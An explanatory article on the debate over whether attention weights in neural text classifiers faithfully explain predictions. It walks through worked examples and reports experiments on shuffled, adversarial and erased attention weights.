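# Is attention a faithful explanation? Sparsemax and the attempt to turn attention weights into rationales

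## Attention weights, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

In a neural network that processes text, attention gives every word a weight and uses the weights to average the network's internal vectors. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility, and researchers often print them as a heatmap over the text, with darker shades for larger weights. Many readers take the dark words to be the reason for the network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this reading is unsafe, and Chaszczewicz (2023) still described the debate as open in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. An older line of work tries to sharpen the heatmap by replacing the usual weighting function with one, such as sparsemax, that gives most words a weight of exactly zero. The few remaining words can then serve as a rationale,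 which is a subset of the input words offered as the reason for a prediction.

### The attentive classifier

Attention became common in language processing through machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. The later dispute began with classifiers that use the same method to assign a text a single label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

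An embedding matrix first turns each word into a vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then reads these vectors and produces a hidden state h_i at each position i. Most of the experiments use a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory) as the encoder. This is a recurrent network that runs over the text once in each direction and joins the two results at every word, so a hidden state can carry information from other words as well as its own.

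The classifier then computes a score z_i for each hidden state by comparing it with another vector, the query q. In question answering, for instance, q encodes the question. Jain and Wallace used two common score functions. The additive score comes from Bahdanau and colleagues:

z_i = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_i + W₂q)

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v. The alternative is the scaled dot product of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer:

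z_i = (h_i · q) / √m

Here m is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. Dividing by √m keeps the scores from growing with m. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance m, so with 64 entries a typical score is about 8 away from zero. After exponentiation, a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight roughly 3,000 times the other, and the gradients that training depends on become very small. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the typical distance from zero to about 1.

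A review classifier has no question to match words against. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) instead used a vector that starts out random and is learned during training. They compared it to a fixed query about which word is informative. In the additive formula, the query term drops out and v serves as the query.

Softmax, the usual function from scores to weights, then gives

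a_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Since an exponential is always positive, no word gets a weight of exactly zero. The weighted sum of the hidden states is the context vector, c = Σ_i a_i h_i. The output layer computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is a trained vector and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

Our example is the review "what a dull film", and ŷ is the probability that a review is positive. The numbers below are invented. Each hidden state has two entries, and θ = (1, 0.5).

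| Word | Score z_i | Weight a_i | Hidden state h_i | a_i × (θ · h_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.5 | 0.13 | (−1, 0) | −0.13 |
| a | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 1) | 0.04 |
| dull | 2 | 0.58 | (−3, 1) | −1.45 |
| film | 1 | 0.21 | (−1, 2) | 0.00 |

The exponentials of the four scores are 1.65, 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 12.76, gives the weights. The context vector is then (−2.08, 1.08), and its product with θ is −1.54. σ(−1.54) is about 0.18, so the classifier rates the review as probably negative.

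A heatmap of this review would show "dull" in a dark shade, "film" in a medium one and the other two words nearly white. The last column of the table shows how much each position adds to θ · c. "Dull" adds almost all of the total, as the heatmap suggests. "Film" has the second-largest weight but adds nothing, because the two entries of its hidden state cancel in the dot product with θ. The weight sets how much of a word's hidden state enters the average, but the word's effect on the prediction also depends on the hidden state itself.

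### How the weights came to be read as reasons

Researchers have inspected attention weights since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and called this "an intuitive way to inspect the (soft-)alignment". When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the large weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the one for "économique" on "Economic", and the one for "européenne" on "European". Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid, because a translated word usually has a counterpart in the source.

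Other fields took up the practice quickly. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a network that captions images. They overlaid the attention weights on each image to show which region went with each word, and used these overlays to get a sense of why the network made particular mistakes. For text classification, Yang and colleagues made the stronger claim that attention gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

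Their evidence for it was partly statistical. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the weight of the word "good" was mostly near zero in one-star reviews, where it often appears in phrases like "not good". As the rating increased, the weight of "good" rose and the weight of "bad" fell. The weights therefore responded to context as a reader would expect, but this does not establish that the predicted rating would have changed without those words.

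A label such as "negative" has no counterpart in the text for a grid to mark, and at least one group noticed the difference. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote that attention provides "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but in the same sentence they restricted the claim to tasks that model an alignment between input and output, such as translation and summarisation. Jain and Wallace left out the restriction when they quoted the sentence three years later as a summary of the common view. They were probably still right about the common view. They listed six works that credit attention with interpretability, including the 2016 paper on sparsemax, and admitted in a footnote that one of the two had made a similar claim himself.

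This reading persisted after their criticism. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, still called each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. Their statement is about vectors, but a heatmap presents the weights as the importance of words.

One respectable reason to read attention weights as explanations is that they take part in the network's computation, so changing a_i changes the context vector. Many other explanation methods work on a finished network from outside. For this reason, some researchers have considered attention "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, replied that proponents must test a claim of inherent interpretability by the same standards as an explanation produced afterwards.

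### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, one can train a second network on human-written explanations and have it produce a fluent justification for each of the model's outputs. Readers may find these justifications convincing even though nothing ensures that they reflect what the model computed.

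The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than giving the judge no explanation.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right, or whether it helps them, does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that shows a heatmap with each prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the predictions with sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the rest, and they make better decisions as a result, even though every heatmap misstates which words the model relied on. Any correlation between how good the explanations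 look and how often the model is right will produce some of this benefit, however little the explanations have to do with the model.

For the same reason, they want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want to exclude the correct labels in a dataset, since these record what a model should have done, and an explanation must account for wrong predictions too.

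Something close to the invented case has happened with images. Chaszczewicz recounts a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. They then applied several popular methods for highlighting the pixels that mattered. For most methods, the maps looked very similar to those from a properly trained network, so a viewer would have recognised the outline of a zero and felt reassured.

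Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap over text as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model than others, which researchers can test by erasing words and checking how the output changes. They do not expect any method to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies what it explains and counterexamples will always turn up. They propose grading faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. This makes it harder to give a yes-or-no answer about attention, but it is better to ask how faithful attention is, and for which tasks and inputs.

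Rationales raise the same issue more strictly, because they leave some words out altogether. Li and colleagues describe 2016 work by Tao Lei and colleagues, who trained a separate component to extract a piece of the text that leads to much the same decision as the whole. Softmax attention, by contrast, gives every word in "what a dull film" some weight, so getting a rationale from it requires choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the rationale is "dull", and at 0.2 it is "dull film".

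### Two importance measures and a rank correlation

Testing a heatmap without relying on people's opinions requires a separate measure of how much each word affects the output. The experiments mainly use two such measures, gradient importance and leave-one-out.

Gradient importance asks how fast the output changes as the input at one position changes slightly. The network receives each word as a long row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the word's place in the vocabulary. Gradient importance is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that 1. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed while they take the derivative, so the measure describes a small change to a word that keeps the weight shown in the heatmap. Writing x_t for the entry that marks the word at position t, the chain rule gives, for the classifier above,

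g_t = ŷ(1 − ŷ) × |Σ_i a_i (θ · ∂h_i/∂x_t)|

The factor in front is the same for every word, so it does not affect how the words rank. The sum runs over all positions because changing one word can alter every hidden state. If each hidden state depended only on its own word, only the term with a_t would remain, and a word's gradient would be its attention weight times a factor specific to that word. Li and colleagues objected to scores of this kind because they rest on the assumption that the output is a linear combination of the inputs, which is rarely true of a neural network.

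Leave-one-out is a cruder method. It deletes one word, reruns the whole model, including attention, on the remaining words, and records how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace measure this as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either probability. Li and colleagues had earlier scored words by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label. Their score can be negative when the model does better without the word, as with "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review in which that word misled their classifier. Their score is useful for finding errors, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, Jain and Wallace's measure is better suited to testing faithfulness because it doesn't use correct labels.

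Kendall's tau then compares the order of the words by attention weight with their order by importance. It goes through every pair of words and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. For n words without ties,

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the review above, the order by attention is "dull", "film", "what", "a". Suppose that deleting "dull" changes the predicted probability by 0.37, deleting "what" by 0.05, "film" by 0.02 and "a" by 0.01. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of words and disagree on "film" and "what", so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The share of pairs in the same order is (tau + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of the pairs agree.

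All pairs count equally. If leave-one-out had ranked "film" above "dull" and otherwise agreed with attention, the score would again be 0.67, even though the heatmap would now highlight the wrong word most strongly. Jain and Wallace concede that many irrelevant words may add noise to the score, and they do not treat either importance measure as the truth about the model.

### Where the positions part

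Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether the hidden state at a word represents that word. Attention weights multiply hidden states, but a heatmap shows them as colours on words. Bahdanau and colleagues already described each of their vectors as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

These tests may not measure faithfulness. If attention and leave-one-out rank the words differently, the attention ranking may be wrong, the leave-one-out ranking may be wrong, or it may be a mistake to expect two summaries of a non-linear model to agree.

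None of this necessarily carries over to Transformers. The classifier above computes one set of weights, just before its output. The Transformer that Vaswani and colleagues described has six encoder layers with eight attention heads each, and each of those 48 heads computes a separate set of weights for every position in the text.

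## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

As far as Jain and Wallace knew in 2019, nobody had formally tested whether the words with large attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain it just as well as the originals.

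Jain and Wallace open with a film review that calls the film "a waste of time". A classifier with an LSTM encoder gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap of its attention weights highlighted "waste". They then constructed different weights for the same hidden states, with the emphasis on "was", and the output was still 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would conclude that "was" led to the negative prediction, but Jain and Wallace think the two words cannot both be responsible.

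A single review is weak evidence, so they ran their tests on ten datasets. Seven are two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, posts about hockey from posts about baseball, or hospital discharge summaries with a diabetes code from those without. Two involve answering questions about a text. In the last, SNLI, a model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Average text length ranges from 8 words in the simplest question-answering task to 2,188 in a set of summaries for patients with anaemia.

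Most of their conclusions concern the bidirectional LSTM, but they also trained an averaging encoder for comparison. This encoder passes each word's vector through one simple layer without using any other word, so attention averages vectors that each depend on a single word. The two encoders performed comparably on the classification tasks, which makes the averaging encoder a reasonable control there, but it did much worse on question answering.

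### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention weights and the two importance measures for some of the datasets. In cells with several figures, each figure is for one label the model can predict.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
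| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News (world / business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (three labels) | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. The share rises to about 83 per cent with the averaging encoder. For the LSTM, agreement is lowest on 20 Newsgroups, at 54 per cent for baseball posts and 56 or 57 per cent for hockey posts. The classifier distinguished the two sports well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.94, but its attention weights gave almost no indication of which words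 its output was sensitive to. The test set is small, at 334 posts.

The correlations are weak, but most are statistically distinguishable from zero. Tau was significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than half of the 20 Newsgroups posts. Jain and Wallace attribute much of this difference to length, since a long text has enough word pairs to detect even a weak correlation.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that how high tau must be for attention to count as an explanation is subjective, so its argument rests more on comparisons between correlations than on their absolute values. Gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other better than attention agrees with either of them, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out is also about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the LSTM. Noise in the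 rankings from many irrelevant words would not by itself explain these differences, because it should have lowered all of the correlations alike.

That is a good answer to the worry about noise, but attention and the importance measures might still agree on the few most important words and disagree about the rest. This matters because people who look at a heatmap mostly look at the darkest words. Jain and Wallace mentioned this possibility but did not test it, because they saw no obvious way to decide how many top words to compare. They suspected that the disagreement came from the LSTM, whose hidden states can mix in information from every word in the text.

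### Shuffling the weights

The second property concerns what would have happened if the weights had been different. The simplest test is to shuffle them. Jain and Wallace ran the trained encoder once on a text and kept the hidden states. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions, computed the new weighted sum and passed it to the output layer. They did this 100 times for each text, measured the change in the output as they had for leave-one-out, and took the median.

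In the invented example "what a dull film", swapping the weights of "dull" and "a" moves the predicted probability from 0.18 to 0.49, so the weights matter there. In the "waste of time" review, the median change was only 0.006.

If a text's attention weights are nearly equal, shuffling them barely alters them, so a small change in the prediction means little. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest weight in each text. For many texts with one very large weight, the prediction still barely changed. Heatmaps of these texts look the most decisive, with one or two words shaded dark and the rest nearly white.

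### Searching for a different heatmap

Random shuffles can miss weights that would preserve the prediction exactly, so Jain and Wallace also searched for such weights directly. They call the result adversarial attention. The search needs a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For weights a and b with the average m = (a + b)/2,

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ_i a_i ln(a_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i b_i ln(b_i/m_i)

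This is 0 when the two sets are identical. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69), reached when they have no word in common, however long the text is.

The search looks for k sets of weights at once, a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᵏ⁾, and maximises

Σ_i JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a) + (1/(k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ʲ⁾)

The first sum pushes every new set away from the model's own weights a. The second pushes the new sets away from each other, so that the search doesn't find the same alternative k times. No set may change the output by more than a tolerance ε. They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers and tiny changes to each can add up. They replaced the strict constraint with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and adjusted the attention weights with a standard gradient-based optimiser, holding the rest of the model fixed. They then recorded the largest divergence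 from the original weights among the sets that ended up within the tolerance.

The four-word review is small enough to search by hand for alternative weights. Putting 0.64 on "what" and 0.36 on "dull" keeps θ · c at −1.54 and the prediction at 0.18, but makes "what" the darkest word on the heatmap. These weights diverge from the originals by about 0.21, and the divergence cannot get much larger. Only "dull" has a θ · h_i low enough to bring the average down to −1.54, so any weights that preserve the prediction must leave about a third of the total on it.

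In real texts, the weights can usually be changed more freely. For many texts across the datasets, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69 but which barely changed the output. Finding them was only slightly harder when the original weights concentrated on a single word, and every dataset contained texts with a dominant weight for which a very different heatmap would have given nearly the same output.

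The exception was diabetes. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the adversarial search found only weights that were fairly close to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, the weights could be changed almost arbitrarily with little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are very precise indicators of the disease, and that the prediction drops if those words get too little weight. Like "dull" in the short review, they have no substitute elsewhere in the text. A negative prediction depends on the absence of such words, which isn't marked at any particular position in the summary.

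Readers cannot identify these cases from the rank correlations in the table. Tau for gradients is lower for positive diabetes predictions (0.38) than for negative ones (0.47), probably because a few decisive words account for very few of the word pairs in a summary of nearly 1,900 words. If so, a heatmap can have a mediocre tau and still be right about the decisive words, at least on some inputs.

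Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights, which no trained model had produced.

### The same tests on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on hospital data, where someone might act on a heatmap. The models read the notes in patients' records and predicted outcomes such as readmission within 30 days and death within a year. Tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with the LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with the averaging encoder. Shuffling the attention weights or replacing them with adversarial ones again left most predictions unchanged.

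Attention improved these models' predictions. Adding it to the LSTM raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for mortality. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Jain and colleagues then replaced the trained LSTM model's attention weights at prediction time with weights derived from a logistic regression, a simple linear model that ignores word order. The regression had learned one coefficient for each word in the vocabulary, and they applied softmax to the absolute values of these coefficients to get the new weights. The AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for mortality, and it rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications after knee surgery. The largest drop was from 0.86 to 0.81, on a task that covers 25 medical conditions.

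The weights borrowed from the logistic regression often differed considerably from the learned ones, so two quite different heatmaps could accompany almost equally good predictions. But the logistic regression had also picked out informative words. The result is evidence that the model can predict almost as well with another sensible set of weights, but it doesn't show that any weights would do.

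### Erasing hidden states until the decision changes

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test to attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set aside the encoder and the original words and checked only whether the weights correctly rank the *hidden states* by their effect on the output. If attention fails this test, the encoder's mixing of information across words cannot fully explain the failure.

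Serrano and Smith set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they again summed to 1, and reran the output layer. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. They tested classifiers of question topics on Yahoo Answers (ten classes) and of review ratings on IMDB (ten classes), Amazon and Yelp (five each). Some models were hierarchical networks of the kind that Yang and colleagues introduced, whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, and others had a single attention layer over words. In both cases, they altered only the last attention layer.

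The first test compared erasing the item with the highest weight to erasing another item chosen at random. Erasing the highest-weighted item nearly always changed the output probabilities more. When it did not, its weight was usually close to that of the random item. These results favour attention, but even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, erasing the two items often had nearly the same effect.

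The effect on the predicted class was even smaller. The next table shows the percentage of test documents in which each erasure changed the class, for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders. The figures are from Serrano and Smith.

| Dataset | Only the highest weight | Only the random weight | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
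| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the top-weighted sentence has more effect than removing a random one on every dataset, but it leaves the class unchanged about 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the average document has only between 4 and 16 sentences. They also note that this could happen even if attention ranked the sentences perfectly. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it, so removing a single sentence would not change the class.

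To allow for this, they erased items cumulatively, from the highest weight downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few erasures, because it puts the items that matter most to the decision first. Finding the smallest set of items whose removal changes the prediction would mean trying every subset, which is infeasible, so they compared attention with three other rankings instead. One was random. Another ordered the items by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, unlike the gradient importance above, which concerns the word. The last multiplied this gradient by the attention weight.

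In "what a dull film", erasing "dull" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.18 to 0.45, so the prediction stays negative. "Film" has the next-highest attention weight, but erasing it as well lowers the probability to 0.39. The prediction turns positive, at 0.62, only after "what" is erased too, leaving just "a". The gradient ranks "what" second, because its hidden state pushes the prediction towards negative, while that of "film" pushes it in neither direction. Erasing "dull" and "what" gives 0.53, so the prediction changes after two erasures in the gradient's order and three in attention's order.

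The same thing happened on a large scale. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradient usually beat attention. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better still.

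The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it accounts for the hidden states and the output layer, which the attention weights alone do not. The comparison is still a fair test of explaining predictions with heatmaps, since heatmaps show only the weights, and it also measures how much they leave out.

In the appendix's results for the first erasure alone, the pure gradient does worse than attention in 14 of the 24 models. For the word-level recurrent model on IMDB, erasing the top item changed the class in 14.6 per cent of documents when attention chose it, 11.0 per cent when the gradient did and 18.5 per cent when the product did. Attention is thus a tolerable guide to the single most important item, but a poorer one to the set of items that supports a decision. This second weakness matters more for reading rationales off the weights, because a rationale is a set.

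Serrano and Smith were also struck by how many items they had to erase, under any ranking, to change a model's decision. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their class until nearly every item was erased, even where the attention layer covered hundreds of words. Softmax typically produces a few large weights and a long tail of small ones, and erasing all the large ones often left the decision unchanged. An explanation that names hundreds of words would be of little use to a reader, even if correct. In models without an encoder, the class changed after far fewer erasures, and ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

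### What the critics conceded

Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the conference, partly in response to an online discussion with Wiegreffe and Pinter. The revised version is more cautious than its title, claiming only that attention's disagreement with both importance measures "ought to give pause to practitioners". The trained attention mechanism may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

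Jain and Wallace also concede that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. For example, "waste" and some other word could each be enough to make a review negative, and a second heatmap would not refute the first. They would want the model to highlight all such words, but they accept that others may be content with a sufficient but incomplete explanation. The adversarial experiment refutes the claim that a heatmap shows the only reason for a prediction, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that a heatmap shows one of several possible reasons.

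Both studies are also narrow in scope. Jain and Wallace left out translation and other text-generation tasks, and their firm conclusions concern recurrent encoders. Serrano and Smith point out that attention with several heads, or in the lower layers of a large model, might behave differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early experiments mostly used encoder models for classification.

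Jain and Wallace also allow that "hard" and "sparse" attention, which select a modest part of the input and give the rest no weight, might explain predictions better. They write that the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". They cite the extraction method of Tao Lei and colleagues and a 2018 paper on sparse attention by Ben Peters and colleagues as promising examples, but did not test either.

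## The case that attention weights can explain predictions

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in the same year. They accepted the correlation results but objected to what Jain and Wallace concluded from the altered weights. They argued that getting the same prediction from different weights does not discredit the weights the model produced.

### Two objections to the altered weights

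Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights of a text as numbers they could set freely. In a trained classifier, a score function computes those weights, and training adjusts its parameters together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Overwriting the weights removes this link to the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the link made attention a candidate explanation in the first place, because the model learned to weight these words.

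In the invented review "what a dull film", putting 0.64 on "what" and 0.36 on "dull" kept the prediction at 0.18. To produce such weights itself, the classifier would have to score "what" above "dull" using the same parameters it uses for every other review. Parameters that favour "what" here would tend to favour it elsewhere, including in reviews where the prediction would then change. Jain and Wallace did not face this constraint because their search treated each text separately.

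Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation does not refute the first. A classifier with two labels reduces a text to a single number, and the average IMDB review in their data has 179 words. Keeping the prediction fixed puts one linear condition on the 179 weights, and making them sum to 1 puts another. The weights can still vary in 177 independent directions, as long as none becomes negative, so we should expect a search to find alternatives. Question answering over CNN articles has many possible answers, so keeping the output fixed constrains the weights more. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that its output was much harder to preserve when Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights.

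This objection is stronger for plausible explanations than for faithful ones. If an explanation only has to be convincing, a second one does not undermine the first. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention does not show how the model gets from input to output. They therefore kept searching for alternative weights, but did so using models that training had actually produced.

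In the slides for their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three requirements for faithful attention: attention must be necessary for the task, the weights must be hard to manipulate, and they must still be useful in a model that processes each word without its context. They ran four tests, all on binary classifiers with LSTM encoders.

### Replacing attention with a plain average

If a model does just as well without attention, its attention weights are a poor explanation of its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each classifier with every attention weight fixed at 1/n for a text of n words, which makes the context vector a plain average of the hidden states. The table gives the F1 scores. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews.

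| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Only the two hospital datasets lose more than 0.03. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. This weakens some of the earlier evidence, since attention agreed least with the importance measures on 20 Newsgroups. But agreement was also modest on IMDB and diabetes, where attention does help.

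The exclusion also narrows the defence, since people print heatmaps for topic classifiers like these. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes a related result by Vashishth and colleagues (2019). When the input is a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention behaves much like a gate that controls how much of each hidden state passes through, and Vashishth and colleagues concluded that its weights do not explain the model's reasoning.

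The uniform test shows only that another model, trained without attention, can do the task. The original AG News classifier might still depend on the weights it learned.

### Eight random seeds

Jain and Wallace reported large divergences between original and adversarial attention weights but did not measure how much the weights vary between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier eight times, using a different random seed to set its starting parameters each time, and compared the attention weights for each text.

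When only the random seed changed, the weights stayed very similar on SST but varied widely on hospital summaries without a diabetes code. Jain and Wallace had found that they could rearrange the weights on these summaries almost at will, which is less impressive if changing the seed has much the same effect.

Seed variation is still a problem for the heatmaps, because a hospital that retrained its model with a new seed could get a different heatmap for the same patient and the same prediction. The models may reach that prediction in different ways, with each heatmap accurate for its own model, or the weights may have little to do with the prediction. The seed test cannot distinguish these possibilities. If Jain and Wallace are right that a negative diagnosis rests on the absence of words that indicate the condition, the second is more likely.

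### An adversary trained end to end

For their main test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to imitate the first while attending to different words. Write a for the attention weights of the original model, b for those of the adversary, and ŷ and ŷ_b for their predictions. For each text, training minimises

TVD(ŷ_b, ŷ) − μ Σ_i b_i ln(b_i/a_i)

TVD is the total variation distance, which Jain and Wallace used to measure output change. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of b from a. It becomes large when the adversary puts weight on words that the original model nearly ignores. The coefficient μ sets the trade-off between keeping the predictions similar and making the attention weights different. The adversary uses the same parameters for every text, so its attention weights cannot be optimized separately for each one.

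The next table shows part of the results for two datasets. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (at most 0.693), averaged over the test texts.

| Dataset | μ | F1 | Change in prediction | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
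| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |

On IMDB, the adversary reaches a divergence of 0.615 while its F1 falls by only 0.001 and its predictions change by about two percentage points on average. On diabetes, a similar divergence lowers F1 by 0.089, which puts the adversary below the classifier with uniform weights. The diabetes weights are therefore much harder to replace, though the adversary can still reach a divergence of 0.409 with almost no loss of F1.

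Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in prediction against how far the attention weights diverged from the original. If attention were hard to manipulate, predictions would start to change as soon as the weights did. On most datasets, they barely changed until the weights were already far from the original, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. Predictions for summaries with a diabetes code came closest to changing as soon as the weights did.

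They still argue that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated the effect. At a comparable divergence, no trained adversary could keep the predictions nearly as close to the originals as the text-by-text search did. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", that search moved all the attention to one incidental word, whereas the trained adversary kept a weight of more than 0.1 on each of several words. The correction reduces the size of the effect, but on IMDB it leaves the original conclusion mostly intact.

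On SST, the adversary may reveal little about ordinary training. The attention weights hardly varied across seeds, yet the adversary could push them to a divergence of 0.624 and still score 0.819. Many sets of weights work for this task, but ordinary training consistently produces similar ones. Someone who wants to know which words a normally trained SST classifier will highlight can ignore the adversary. But this stability does not establish that the highlighted words cause the predictions, since all the runs may learn to put weight on emotive words.

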